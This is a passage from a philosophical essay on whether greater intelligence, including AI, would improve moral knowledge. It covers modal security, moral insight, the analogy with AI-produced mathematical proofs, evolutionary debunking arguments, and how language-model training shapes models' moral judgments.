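### Beliefs that could not easily have been false

Clarke-Doane questions whether the lack of an explanation undermines moral beliefs at all. His argument uses two conditions, safety and sensitivity. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have formed a false belief in the same way. It is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. A driver who reads a working fuel gauge usually forms a safe and sensitive belief about how much fuel is left. A driver who always assumes that the tank is full has an insensitive belief, because he would still hold it if the tank were empty. If a pill gives someone random beliefs about fuel, even the ones that happen to be true are unsafe.

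Clarke-Doane proposes a principle called Modal Security, according to which information undermines a whole class of beliefs only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both safe and sensitive. He argues that the reliability challenge gives us no such reason for basic moral beliefs, provided they are true. A later paper, *Modal Security* (2019), examines a version of the principle about single beliefs.

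If it is a necessary truth that killing one's children is bad, there is no possible situation in which it is false and people believe it anyway. On the standard interpretation of "had it been false", the belief is therefore automatically sensitive. Whether it is also safe depends on whether people could easily have believed something different. If evolution was more or less bound to make parents think that killing their children is bad, they could not easily have believed otherwise, so the evolutionary history that seemed to threaten the belief would make it safe.

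This argument assumes that our moral beliefs are true, just as Field assumes that our mathematical beliefs are true. Clarke-Doane admits that some religious believers could defend their beliefs in the same way, and that such a defence would not show that those beliefs are in good standing.

Several critics think that a belief can be safe and sensitive and still be undermined. Cutter uses a case from Dustin Crummett about goblins who have a strong intuition that a being called the Judge rewards and punishes everyone after death. The goblins think that the Judge exists necessarily but did not create the world or give them this intuition. They know that evolution gave it to them because goblins are naturally mischievous and would not cooperate unless they expected judgment. By their own account, the Judge had to exist and they could not easily have believed otherwise. It still seems that they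 should stop trusting the intuition once they know where it came from.

Lutz describes a simpler case. A stage hypnotist hypnotizes Connie so that whenever a bell rings, she believes that methane is a compound of carbon and hydrogen. The claim is a necessary truth, and the bell can produce no other belief in her, so Lutz counts her belief as both safe and sensitive. But the hypnotist picked the claim at random, so Connie is right only by accident. One could reply that her belief is unsafe because the hypnotist could easily have picked a false claim, but that reply doesn't work for the goblins, whose belief was more or less inevitable. Clarke-Doane could say instead that the goblins never had good reason to trust their intuition, but a critic could then ask what makes human moral intuitions any better.

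Even if Clarke-Doane is right, his argument shows only that present beliefs may be in order, and gives almost no reason to expect a smarter thinker's beliefs to be more accurate. Any belief in a necessary truth is automatically sensitive, even one taken from a horoscope. Safety also helps least where people disagree. Clarke-Doane writes in the abstract of *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy* (2022) that the reliability challenge arises to the extent that we could easily have had different beliefs. Someone raised on a pig farm could easily have had different beliefs about pigs if raised in a vegetarian family. A very thorough reasoner might reach the same view from either upbringing and so could less easily have held a different one, but the view would be safe only if it were also true.

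### Insight as a basic faculty

Many intuitionists would reply that moral insight is a basic faculty, and that basic faculties need no further defence. Huemer points out that nobody can show memory to be reliable without relying on it, and the philosopher Selim Berker makes the same point about perception. Berker imagines finding a history book of unknown origin that contains a story about officials destroying all the inaccurate books of its kind, and he thinks this story gives us no reason to trust the book.

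Carlsmith responds with the example of another book. According to its text, a king's monkey produced it by jumping on a collection of pens, and it happens to be accurate. We may not need a book to contain evidence of its own reliability, but we should stop trusting it if the best account of its origin makes its accuracy a fluke. The same seems true of a faculty. Calling moral insight basic is not enough if everything we learn about its origins suggests that its results could be right only by luck.

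Insight therefore has to involve more than a feeling of certainty. Part of the reason people believe that agony is bad would have to be that it is bad. Carlsmith thinks this explanation might not need to be causal, since it seems natural to say that mathematicians believe there is no largest prime because there is none. Lutz argues that knowledge without inference always requires a direct explanatory link of some kind, and that non-natural facts can't provide one, because by his definition they explain none of our observations. A non-naturalist could reject the definition and say that moral facts explain some beliefs without causing them, but would then have to hold that neuroscience leaves out part of the explanation.

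A real faculty of insight might also depend on luck. Cutter considers the idea that feeling indignant at people who take benefits without contributing enables us to perceive that what they do is wrong. If so, the wrongness would help to explain our belief, but it would still be a coincidence that evolution made us indignant at the right things. He compares this to guessing the combination of a vault and reading the secret documents inside. The documents explain what the reader believes about them, but guessing the combination was extraordinarily lucky.

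If moral insight exists, it gives more reason than safety or third factors do to hope that greater intelligence would improve moral knowledge. If this insight is part of a general ability to reason, a better reasoner would grasp more moral truths, including basic premises that no human has noticed. But a system could become far more intelligent without gaining any moral insight if that insight is a separate ability or depends on having the right emotions.

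Carlsmith points out that if reason gives access to moral truth, aliens that evolved separately should tend to come to agree with us about basic moral premises as both sides learn more. A realist who relies on luck has no grounds to predict this. Carlsmith doubts that a superintelligent AI built to make paperclips would come to see that happiness is better. Defenders of moral insight often answer by pointing to mathematics, where we expect intelligent aliens to agree with us even though numbers cause nothing.

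## The comparison with mathematics

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, Bentham's Bulldog points out that an AI capable of taking over the world would have to know a lot of mathematics. It would also know modal facts, which are facts about what is possible or necessary, such as that there can't be a married bachelor. Bentham's Bulldog considers all these facts non-natural, and concludes that an AI able to figure them out could figure out non-natural moral facts too.

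The argument has three premises: a highly capable AI will know mathematical and modal facts, those facts are non-natural, and an AI that can learn one kind of non-natural fact can learn another. Few people doubt that AI can learn mathematics. Some philosophers deny that mathematical facts are non-natural, including Field, who thinks that numbers don't exist. But the third premise, that the ability carries over from mathematics to morality, is the weakest. Calling facts non-natural only denies that they belong to nature, and two subjects can both be non-natural but require quite different methods.

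Bentham's Bulldog defends this premise by arguing that intelligence is general. We can imagine a brilliant reasoner who is right about everything except evolution, but we would still expect a very intelligent AI to accept evolution. However, fossils and DNA provide evidence for evolution, and collapsing bridges would reveal an AI's mistakes in calculus, but no comparable evidence would correct its mistaken moral premises.

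The argument still has some force against sceptics. If nobody could know facts that cause nothing, nobody could know that there are infinitely many primes. A sceptic who accepts mathematical knowledge therefore has to find a relevant difference between mathematics and morality, and the way AI systems have recently succeeded in mathematics suggests one.

### What AI proved in 2026

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Two other results from that month are simpler examples of what such proofs establish.

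A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the obvious method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that methods can reach or come arbitrarily close to. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that researchers had lowered the upper limit to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many expected the true value to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, and in November it released another that it is no lower. Doubling the number of rows and columns in two very large matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the best possible method, compared with 8 with the obvious one.

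The other result is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved using an unreleased Claude model. It concerns formulas whose variables are switches, each either on (1) or off (0), and whose value always stays between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example with four switches:

0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

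Flipping switch 4 always changes the value by 0.5, far more than flipping any other switch does. A switch's influence is the square of the change it makes, averaged over all settings, so switch 4 has an influence of 0.25. The formula's degree, d, is the largest number of switches multiplied together in any term, here 2.

The conjecture is that if a formula's value varies by more than a negligible amount, some switch must have an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of d, however many switches there are. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that PSI's proof gives an influence of at least about 1/d⁶. He and Andris Ambainis had already shown that, if the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about a long string of random bits with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs.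 The quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a formula of this kind, so an ordinary computer can estimate it by reading influential bits until the remaining ones hardly affect it.

### What a proof checker certifies

Aaronson announced the result before he understood the proof. He believed it because other experts had gone through the proof and a program called Lean had accepted it.

Lean is a proof checker. Someone writes a claim and its proof in a formal language, and Lean tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, earlier results and axioms (statements a proof may assume). For example, two even numbers add up to an even number, because we can write them as 2a and 2b, and 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Lean would check that the definition of "even" permits the first step and a rule of arithmetic the second. It checks a proof of several hundred pages in the same way, so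 a person can rely on a proof that would take years to understand.

A person still has to check that the formal claim is the intended one. Maier notes that the formal version of the 9/4 result covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper also allows division. The difference hardly matters for the exponent, but checking the proof in Lean doesn't establish that.

Lean also doesn't test whether its axioms are true. The 9/4 result relies on Lean's three standard axioms. If someone added the axiom that people must keep every promise, Lean would verify a proof that people must keep promises obtained by trickery. The proof would be valid, so anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to reject the axiom.

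The proofs of 2026 therefore show that AI can be extraordinarily good at working out what follows from axioms that people already accept. They are much weaker evidence that AI can tell which axioms are true, because finding these proofs didn't require that ability.

### A question the axioms leave open

Mathematicians also have questions that they can't settle from their standard axioms. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which is about the sizes of infinite collections. Two collections are the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, for instance, since we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. In the nineteenth century Georg Cantor proved that there are more points on a line than whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis is that no infinite collection of those points has a size in between.

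Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that the standard axioms of set theory can't refute the continuum hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they can't prove it. Both results assume that the axioms don't contradict each other, which nearly all mathematicians believe. A computer that generated every valid proof from those axioms would never prove or refute the hypothesis, however fast it ran. An AI could settle the matter by adding a new axiom, but it would need a reason to choose that axiom over one with the opposite consequence.

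Intelligence might still help with that choice. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) describes the philosopher Peter Koellner's view that theoretical reason, guided by mathematical practice and advanced results, can limit which incompatible systems are equally legitimate. For example, mathematicians might favour an axiom because it explains why several separate results hold, or reject one because it has bizarre consequences. A better mathematician would discover more of these connections and consequences, but deciding how much they count for or against an axiom takes judgement that Lean can't check.

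### Moral theorems and moral axioms

Some moral questions resemble theorems. Suppose that one population is better than another whenever it contains more total happiness. Ten billion people with 100 units of happiness each have one trillion units in total, while two trillion people with one unit each have two trillion. It follows that the larger population is better, even though each life in it is barely worth living. The proof assistant Lean could check this argument, and an AI could find much longer ones, including proofs that several attractive principles can't all be true.

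Whether to accept the conclusion is more like a question about axioms. Parfit, who made it famous, called it repugnant. Someone who agrees can give up the principle about total happiness, and someone who finds the principle compelling can accept the conclusion. Neither response is contradictory. The same is true of disputes over whether moral standing depends on sentience or rationality, and over how much a promise weighs against a benefit to a stranger.

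A reader commenting on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* compares basic moral assumptions with Euclid's postulates. His parallel postulate seemed beyond question for centuries, until mathematicians found consistent geometries in which it is false. The reader suspects that an intelligent being could likewise start from unfamiliar moral axioms and derive a coherent morality that most humans would find appalling.

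A rationalist could reply that some moral axioms are not optional in this way. "Agony is bad" seems more like "every whole number has a next one" than like the continuum hypothesis, and perhaps any competent thinker can see that the first two are true. But people already accept that agony is bad, and disagreements about basic premises are harder to settle in ethics than in mathematics. Most mathematicians accept the same standard axioms, so a valid proof from them usually ends a dispute, while moral philosophers have no agreed set of axioms to argue from.

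### Many geometries and a single decision

Someone who shares Bentham's Bulldog's optimism could point out that mathematicians didn't prove their axioms from anything deeper. If they nevertheless know that the axioms are true, thinking must be able to reveal more than which claims follow from others. Clarke-Doane argues in *Morality and Mathematics* that mathematical beliefs have no better claim than moral beliefs to be self-evident or provable. But he thinks there is a way to defend mathematical knowledge that doesn't work for questions about what to do.

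The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees on a flat surface and to more on a sphere. The two geometries don't compete, because each is true of its own kind of surface. Mathematical pluralists extend this idea to the rest of mathematics. *Is mathematics like a game?* (2023) describes a version of pluralism in which every consistent mathematical theory is true of its own domain. The continuum hypothesis would then be true of some universes of sets and false of others.

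According to *Higher-Order Platonism and Multiversism* (2023), Clarke-Doane thinks pluralism can explain why our mathematical beliefs are reliable. If every consistent theory is true of something, mathematicians who avoid contradictions could hardly have ended up with false beliefs, so their beliefs are safe even without any special insight into which axioms are correct.

Now suppose that morality works the same way. In the case of the hospital with one dose of a drug, one consistent moral system implies that the doctor ought to give it to the patient who would gain forty years rather than the one who would gain two. Another implies that she ought* to toss a coin, where "ought*" is that system's counterpart of "ought". If each system is true of its own domain, the doctor can know all about both without making a mistake. But unlike a mathematician, who can study flat and curved surfaces without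 choosing between them, she has to decide what to do with the dose. Knowing that she ought to do one thing and ought* to do another doesn't settle that.

Clarke-Doane concludes that practical questions are not questions of fact. If he is right, an AI could know every fact about what the doctor ought and ought* to do and still be unable to determine from those facts alone what to advise her.

A realist can reply that the two systems do not have equal authority. When the doctor asks what to do, she is asking what she ought to do, in the only sense of "ought" that settles her question. "Ought*" might pick out some other property of actions, as "customary" does, but that property has no authority over her decision. If people in another society used "ought*" to decide how to act, they would be disagreeing with us about what to do, not just using a word with a different meaning. The realist can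 therefore keep a single moral truth, but loses the easy answer to the reliability challenge. A consistent thinker can now accept the wrong system, so the realist still has to explain why anyone would accept the right one.

The realist can also question whether pluralism is true of mathematics. *Hierarchical Multiverse of Sets* (2023) objects that radical pluralism sacrifices objectivity and has to reject mathematical intuition. Pluralism seems especially doubtful for ordinary arithmetic. Either every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes or some such number isn't, and it is hard to believe that both answers are correct, each for its own numbers. Koellner rejects Rudolf Carnap's argument for pluralism about arithmetic. If such questions each have only one correct answer, people know objective facts that cause nothing, which gives moral realists a better precedent. But almost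 nobody disputes the basic axioms of arithmetic, so the precedent is less helpful for a disagreement about hens.

### Tasks without an automatic check

AI's performance on other tasks gives some evidence of how far its mathematical ability carries over. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

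METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar weakness. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring these arguments is closer to moral philosophy than matrix multiplication is, although someone can judge arguments well without knowing which moral premises are true.

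Part of the explanation is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, they reward a model for successful attempts, which is easiest when a computer can check the results. A model can attempt a million proofs and receive a reward for each one that the proof checker Lean accepts. No program can check whether a hen's pain matters as much as a person's. Developers can reward the answers that human raters prefer, but this teaches the model what the raters believe, whether or not they are right.

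The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks may narrow as models improve. Experts often agree on whether a research paper is good, which gives developers a target even without an automatic check. But experts disagree about disputed moral premises, and nobody has an independent answer to compare their views with. A model could learn to write papers that philosophers admire and still start from false premises. Developers could instead choose a way of reasoning that does well on checkable questions, but they would have to assume that it also works on moral questions.

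## Evolutionary debunking of human moral beliefs

People who felt bound to feed their children and return favours tended to leave more descendants, whether or not they really had these obligations. Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments claim that this history leaves our moral beliefs unjustified. They go further than the reliability challenge because they explain where the beliefs came from without appealing to moral truth. If they are right, a more intelligent thinker who started from human moral beliefs would have the same problem.

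### Street's dilemma

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. They could in principle have thought the opposite, or that an object's being purple was a reason to scream at it. But ancestors who thought it good to attack their children would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them, which suggests that some of these tendencies are older than our species.

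In Street's account, natural selection influenced moral beliefs indirectly. It acted on basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, and people later built considered judgments on those tendencies. Nobody inherits the belief that one ought to help those who help you, for example. People can reject a tendency once they notice it, but Street thinks that different tendencies would have led to a very different morality. When a male lion kills cubs that are not his own, their mothers soon accept him as a mate. If humans had evolved to behave this way, we would probably think differently about infanticide.

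A realist has to explain how this process relates to independent moral truths. If there is no relation, Street argues, the process is like letting the wind and tides steer a boat bound for Bermuda. The boat might get there, but only by luck. Because so many sets of values are possible, she concludes that most of our moral beliefs would then probably be false.

The realist could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who recognized moral truths. Derek Parfit suggested that humans might have evolved an ability to respond to reasons, just as cheetahs evolved speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. A Venus flytrap feeds itself by snapping shut when an insect lands, though the plant knows no truth about what it ought to do. Similarly, people who judge that they should feed their children tend to feed them, which is enough to explain why the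 judgment spread.

This explanation doesn't need moral facts, and it is clearer about what the benefit was. An animal that fails to notice a predator may get eaten, but it is hard to say what would happen to one that failed to notice a non-natural fact. The explanation also accounts for tendencies that many people now consider mistaken, such as caring less about outsiders. Favouring one's own group could help people reproduce even if it was wrong, but an ability to detect moral truth should not have produced that bias.

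Street concludes that realism is false, but she doesn't think people lack moral knowledge. If moral truth depends on our attitudes, the fact that evolution shaped them doesn't threaten our moral knowledge. She admits that the details of her evolutionary claims are speculative. She also thinks realists have no third option, though third-factor explanations are meant to provide one.

### Joyce's pill

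Richard Joyce gives a simpler example in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). You believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and then you discover that somebody once slipped you a pill that makes people believe this. Joyce thinks the discovery should undermine your confidence, even though the belief is true. The discovery is an undercutting defeater, because it removes your reason for thinking Napoleon lost without suggesting that he won. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, gives the example of someone who thinks a wall is green and then learns that she is red-green colour-blind, so looking at the wall again would not help her.

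You could recover your belief about Waterloo by opening a history book. Debunkers think we can't recover our moral beliefs in a similar way, because the intuitions we would use to check them have the same evolutionary origin.

However, evolution doesn't control our beliefs as completely as the pill does. McKay, who defends debunking, cites Guy Kahane's observation that almost every justified belief depends partly on something unrelated to whether it is true. You believe a table is red partly because the lights are on, and they would be on whatever the table's colour. Your belief is still justified, because the table's colour also affects what you see. So debunkers have to show that evolution prevented anything sensitive to moral truth from guiding our beliefs, which is much harder than showing that evolution influenced them.

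In *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2021) imagines a case in which evolution takes the place of the pill. The people of a distant planet feel obliged to stay out of certain regions, but can give no reason except that the regions are forbidden. Their philosophers debate whether to minimize the total time people spend there or to weigh the duty to keep out against other duties. Visiting scientists find lead underground and infer that the regions once contained radioactive thorium, which damaged eggs and sperm. Natural selection would have favoured an aversion to these regions, but the thorium has since decayed.

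Koon thinks that once these people hear the explanation, they can no longer justifiably believe that the regions are forbidden. This seems right, and their cleverest philosopher could not restore the belief by working out a more elegant theory of forbiddenness. So evolutionary history can undermine a moral belief, at least in principle. But the case is unusually easy because these people have no reason for their belief beyond the feeling, whereas someone who condemns slavery can point to what it does to slaves.

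### Debunking some moral beliefs but not others

Street and Joyce make global arguments, which apply to moral beliefs in general. A local argument applies only to some moral beliefs and can rely on others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, William FitzPatrick uses the belief that interracial marriage is wrong as an example of one we can debunk. The arguments for it have consistently failed, and racial prejudice readily explains why people held it. A more intelligent thinker should be good at finding both the flaws in the arguments for a belief and the causes that explain why people hold it.

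Other local arguments are more contentious. Most people would divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but think it wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. Joshua Greene attributes the difference to an evolved alarm at hands-on violence, and thinks this casts doubt on theories that forbid the push. FitzPatrick proposes testing this with a case in which flipping a switch would knock the man off the bridge. If people still object, their objection can't be due only to the hands-on violence.

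Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer make a more ambitious local argument in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They defend a demanding version of Sidgwick's principle of benevolence, on which we should promote everyone's good without favouring anyone. Selection can easily explain why people favour themselves, their families and their friends, but it is harder to see how selection would favour giving up one's savings for strangers on another continent. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore attribute this principle to reason and dismiss the beliefs that conflict with it as products of evolution. If they are right, we should expect more intelligent thinkers to be more impartial.

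But the principle requires us to promote everyone's good without specifying what is good. To apply it, we need further beliefs, such as that suffering is bad. Few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that minded being burned were more likely to survive. If an evolutionary explanation is a reason to distrust the belief that parents have special duties, it is just as much a reason to distrust the belief that pain is bad.

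FitzPatrick adds that impartiality itself might have an evolutionary explanation. If our ancestors lived in small groups and rarely met outsiders, feeling sympathy for everyone they met would have put them at little disadvantage. People could later have extended that sympathy to distant strangers by reasoning consistently.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that centuries of reflection have revealed good reasons to be impartial, whatever the origins of our sympathy. FitzPatrick thinks this would be a fair answer, but that people who believe in special duties to their children could give it too. To choose between the two views, we would have to compare the reasons for each. The conflict between impartial benevolence and our reproductive interests doesn't settle the question, since a mistaken moral belief, such as the belief that one is obliged to starve, can conflict with those interests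 too.

### Whether reflection can escape its origins

FitzPatrick's main reply to the global argument is that people can reason their way beyond what evolution gave them. For example, someone may believe that there is a prime number between 5,000 and 10,000 because she has followed a proof that every whole number above 1 has a prime between it and its double. We explain her belief by citing the proof, not the needs of hunter-gatherers. FitzPatrick calls such thinking autonomous, meaning it follows the standards of its subject instead of specific evolved tendencies.

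He thinks that much moral reflection is autonomous too. Someone who believes that human trafficking is wrong can cite the suffering it causes and the rights it violates. If these features do make it wrong, she may believe it is wrong because she has recognized that they do. Some people think that everyone should stop having children, which is hard to explain as a belief that helped their ancestors reproduce.

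Among the replies to debunking, FitzPatrick's most strongly supports the hope that intelligence improves moral knowledge. Street objects that an ability to grasp independent moral truths would have to be as specialized as the human eye, and that nothing so complex would arise as a side effect. FitzPatrick answers that people need only general reasoning and the ability to use concepts such as "ought" to grasp these truths, just as they need no special organ to do metaphysics. If he is right, a system with better general reasoning should be able to grasp more moral truths.

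Street also argues against relying on reflection to correct for evolution's influence on our values, as a realist might propose. Street points out that people can assess a value only by relying on other values. If evolution distorted all of them, the values people used in reflection would be distorted too.

McKay develops this into a "garbage in, garbage out" argument. A scientist whose assistants give him inaccurate data can't make the data accurate by thinking carefully about them. Reflection has to start from some moral judgments, and McKay asks where these could come from, since they can't all come from reflection. He doesn't think emotional experience can supply them independently, because our emotions evolved too. He thinks culture is no better, because moral ideas can spread by making a society richer or better at war, whether or not they are true.

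McKay thinks mathematics avoids this problem because selection favoured accurate starting beliefs about it. An ancestor who saw three lions enter the long grass and two leave was safer believing that one was still there. Proofs about large primes build on simple beliefs of this kind. The same general ability to reason could therefore produce true conclusions in mathematics but false ones in ethics, if the moral premises are false.

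The lab example understates what reflection can do, because careful thinking can improve some bad data. If ten thermometers have random errors, their average will usually be closer to the true temperature than a typical single reading. A good reasoner might likewise correct moral intuitions that vary with mood or the wording of a question. But if all ten thermometers read five degrees too high, averaging the readings won't help, and comparing them won't reveal the error. Debunkers think evolution caused an error of this second kind in our moral intuitions, which greater intelligence could not remove by making them more consistent.

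FitzPatrick charges that the argument begs the question by assuming that our moral beliefs are mostly unreliable. McKay replies that he assumes only that the inputs to reflection are likely to mislead us, and infers that the resulting beliefs are likely to mislead us too. That answers the charge as he describes it, but realists can also dispute the assumption about inputs. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking of Ethical Realism* (2015), FitzPatrick suggests that many of our intuitions may come from "more recent encounters with value". Perhaps someone who watches a slave auction can simply see that it is wrong. Evolutionary biology doesn't rule this out, but it gives us no reason to believe it.

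This defence requires the wrongness of the auction to help explain why the person believes it is wrong, so it is less useful to anyone who thinks that moral facts are causally inert. FitzPatrick thinks that realists probably can't save their view once they concede that moral truths play no part in explaining our moral beliefs. A non-naturalist who makes that concession can still say that reflection frees people from evolved tendencies, but that freedom doesn't connect their beliefs with moral facts.

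### Judging our own reliability

Katia Vavova objects that we can't judge our moral beliefs unreliable without assuming something about what morality is like. A sailor who thinks the wind has blown her off course must have some idea where she was supposed to go. If we set aside all our moral beliefs, then for all we know, acting rightly consists in doing whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, in which case evolution would have been an excellent guide. If we keep some moral beliefs, we can say where evolution misled us, perhaps about outsiders, but then we are no longer doubting all our moral beliefs at once.

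Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, answers her by treating our evolutionary history as higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well we are judging a subject rather than about the subject itself. For example, if you learn that a drug has impaired your mathematical reasoning, you should stop trusting your recent calculations, even if they all seem correct when you repeat them. Koon thinks that when we assess our own reliability, we may use only independent evidence, meaning evidence we can judge without relying on the ability in question. Otherwise, an astrologer could use astrology to show that astrology is reliable.

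Koon's version of the debunking argument has four premises. The first is that selection shaped our moral instincts mainly for purposes other than producing true moral beliefs, above all to help people cooperate. The second is that, if realism is true, this is independent evidence that the instincts are unreliable, unless some other faculty can confirm our moral beliefs. The third is that no other faculty can confirm them. The fourth is that if the independent evidence suggests our moral beliefs are unreliable, they are no longer justified. This fourth premise also blocks third-factor explanations, because they rely on a moral premise.

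According to Koon, we can recognize that a belief is unreliable without knowing much about its subject. If you used a roulette wheel with 38 numbers to pick your answer to a question with 38 possible answers, you should think the answer is probably wrong, even if you know nothing else about the question. Koon argues that the evolution of morality resembles roulette in important ways.

The example answers Vavova's general principle well, but it doesn't establish that our moral beliefs are mostly false. We can calculate the odds in roulette because we know how many outcomes there are and that the wheel doesn't favour the correct one. We can't count the possible moralities, and whether a process that favours cooperation also favours moral truth is partly a moral question. The drug case is different because researchers can mark people's sums to find out that the drug impairs them. The independent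 evidence therefore supports the weaker conclusion that we have no reason from outside morality to think evolution guided us well.

Realists can compare moral insight with eyesight, which we also trust without outside confirmation. But the origins of our moral beliefs give us less reassurance than the origins of our eyesight. Biologists find that eyesight evolved because seeing accurately helped animals survive, and they find no comparable role for moral truth.

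Some critics also think debunking arguments undermine themselves. The arguments rely on the principle that we should give up beliefs from an unreliable source, but that principle is about what we ought to believe, and evolution may have shaped our acceptance of it too. Koon replies that this creates an inconsistency only for debunkers who are realists about such principles. He adds that if the objection worked, even evidence that someone's whole capacity for normative reasoning was impaired could never undermine their moral beliefs.

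### Which arguments survive

Local debunking arguments are strongest, provided there are reasons to doubt a belief besides its origins, as there are for the belief that interracial marriage is wrong. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument is weaker, because evolution may explain their own premises as easily as their opponents'. Greater intelligence would help with local debunking, since it takes skill to find flaws in the arguments for a belief and to test rival explanations of why people hold it.

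The global argument is less successful as a refutation of realism in general. Biologists haven't shown that evolution leaves no room for moral insight, and Vavova is right that it is hard to show that people are mostly wrong about morality without saying anything about what is right. The argument is much stronger against a realist who already accepts that moral facts play no part in explaining our moral beliefs. Baker-Hytch observes that some debunkers fall back on this point when critics question their evolutionary claims. He notes that if this is all they mean, their argument applies equally to any other subject whose facts have no effects.

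Evolution still adds to that older challenge by weakening a common reason for trusting moral intuitions. Realists sometimes point out that people in very different societies agree, for example, that parents should care for their children. They may agree because each society has recognized a moral truth, or because they all descend from people who cared for their children. If the second explanation is right, we would expect the same agreement even if there were no such truth.

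## Whether debunking arguments apply to AI

Debunkers distrust human moral beliefs only because natural selection shaped them without regard to their truth. Another process could do the same, so the argument could also apply to a language model, which did not evolve by natural selection. A model learns to produce text from a vast amount of human writing, and its developers then train it further to give better answers. Whether the argument applies to its moral judgments depends on whether moral truth plays any part in this training.

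### How a language model gets its moral judgments

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the actual next word more likely. If the text is a letter from 1820 defending slavery, the algorithm makes the model more likely to predict the defence, just as it would with an attack on slavery in another letter. Moral truth can affect this stage only if it affected what people wrote.

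Models already have recognizable moral judgments at the end of pretraining. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, drew these judgments out by looking for the set of verdicts that fit together best according to the model. On two collections of human moral judgments, the results matched the human verdicts more often than chatbots' answers did. One collection, the Norm Bank, comes mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Making a model's judgments more coherent therefore brought them closer to what these people think. We would expect this if the model had learned its morality from human writing, and the test could not show whether the people were right.

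Developers next train the model to imitate examples of good answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that this stage largely settles a model's stance on contested topics. When they trained a small model on real conversations between people and a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. When they used machine-written examples instead, the same model hardly became more neutral, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 15 points. The model had learned nothing new about immigration that could justify the difference.

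Finally, developers reward the model for answers that meet some standard. Human raters may choose the better of two answers, or an AI may judge answers by a written list of principles. In both cases, moral truth influences the rewards only if the raters or whoever wrote the principles know some of it. Developers also reward correct mathematics, but that could improve the model's moral knowledge only if mathematical ability carries over to ethics.

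Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, came close to testing whether post-training favours true opinions. They trained eleven copies of a model, each on a different set of answers to survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. The sets ranged from entirely Republican answers to entirely Democratic ones. Among the trained copies' answers that matched either party, the Democratic share ranged from 0% to 99%. Where the parties contradict each other, at most one is right, but the training could instil either view.

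The models also tended to exaggerate whichever view was more common in their examples. Letting them reason before answering reduced the exaggeration, but their answers still followed the mixture of opinions in the training set. If reasoning led them to the truth, we would expect models trained on opposite answers to move towards the same ones. The models were small and the questions came from opinion surveys, so a much more capable system might be less influenced by its training. Even so, the experiment provides no evidence that the training methods themselves favour true answers.

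### Inheritance

An AI may inherit human moral intuitions, including their defects. Evolution would then have indirectly shaped the AI's beliefs, and the debunking argument would apply to them as much as to ours. For example, an AI has no children, but it will probably agree that parents should put their own children first, because it has read many statements that they should. The AI would also inherit whatever moral knowledge people have.

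However, current models' moral judgments differ somewhat from ours. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, models make almost the same choice every time, while human responses are more mixed. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of American adults. Most models gave more weight than the average adult to the moral concerns that liberals emphasize, and the gap grew as models became more capable. This could equally be progress beyond human prejudice or a drift away from the truth, because the human average is not a standard of moral correctness.

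*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that even the models that agreed most often with majority human verdicts gave systematically different reasons than people did. Models therefore inherit much of what they say about morality from humans, but some of it seems to come from the training itself.

### Replacement

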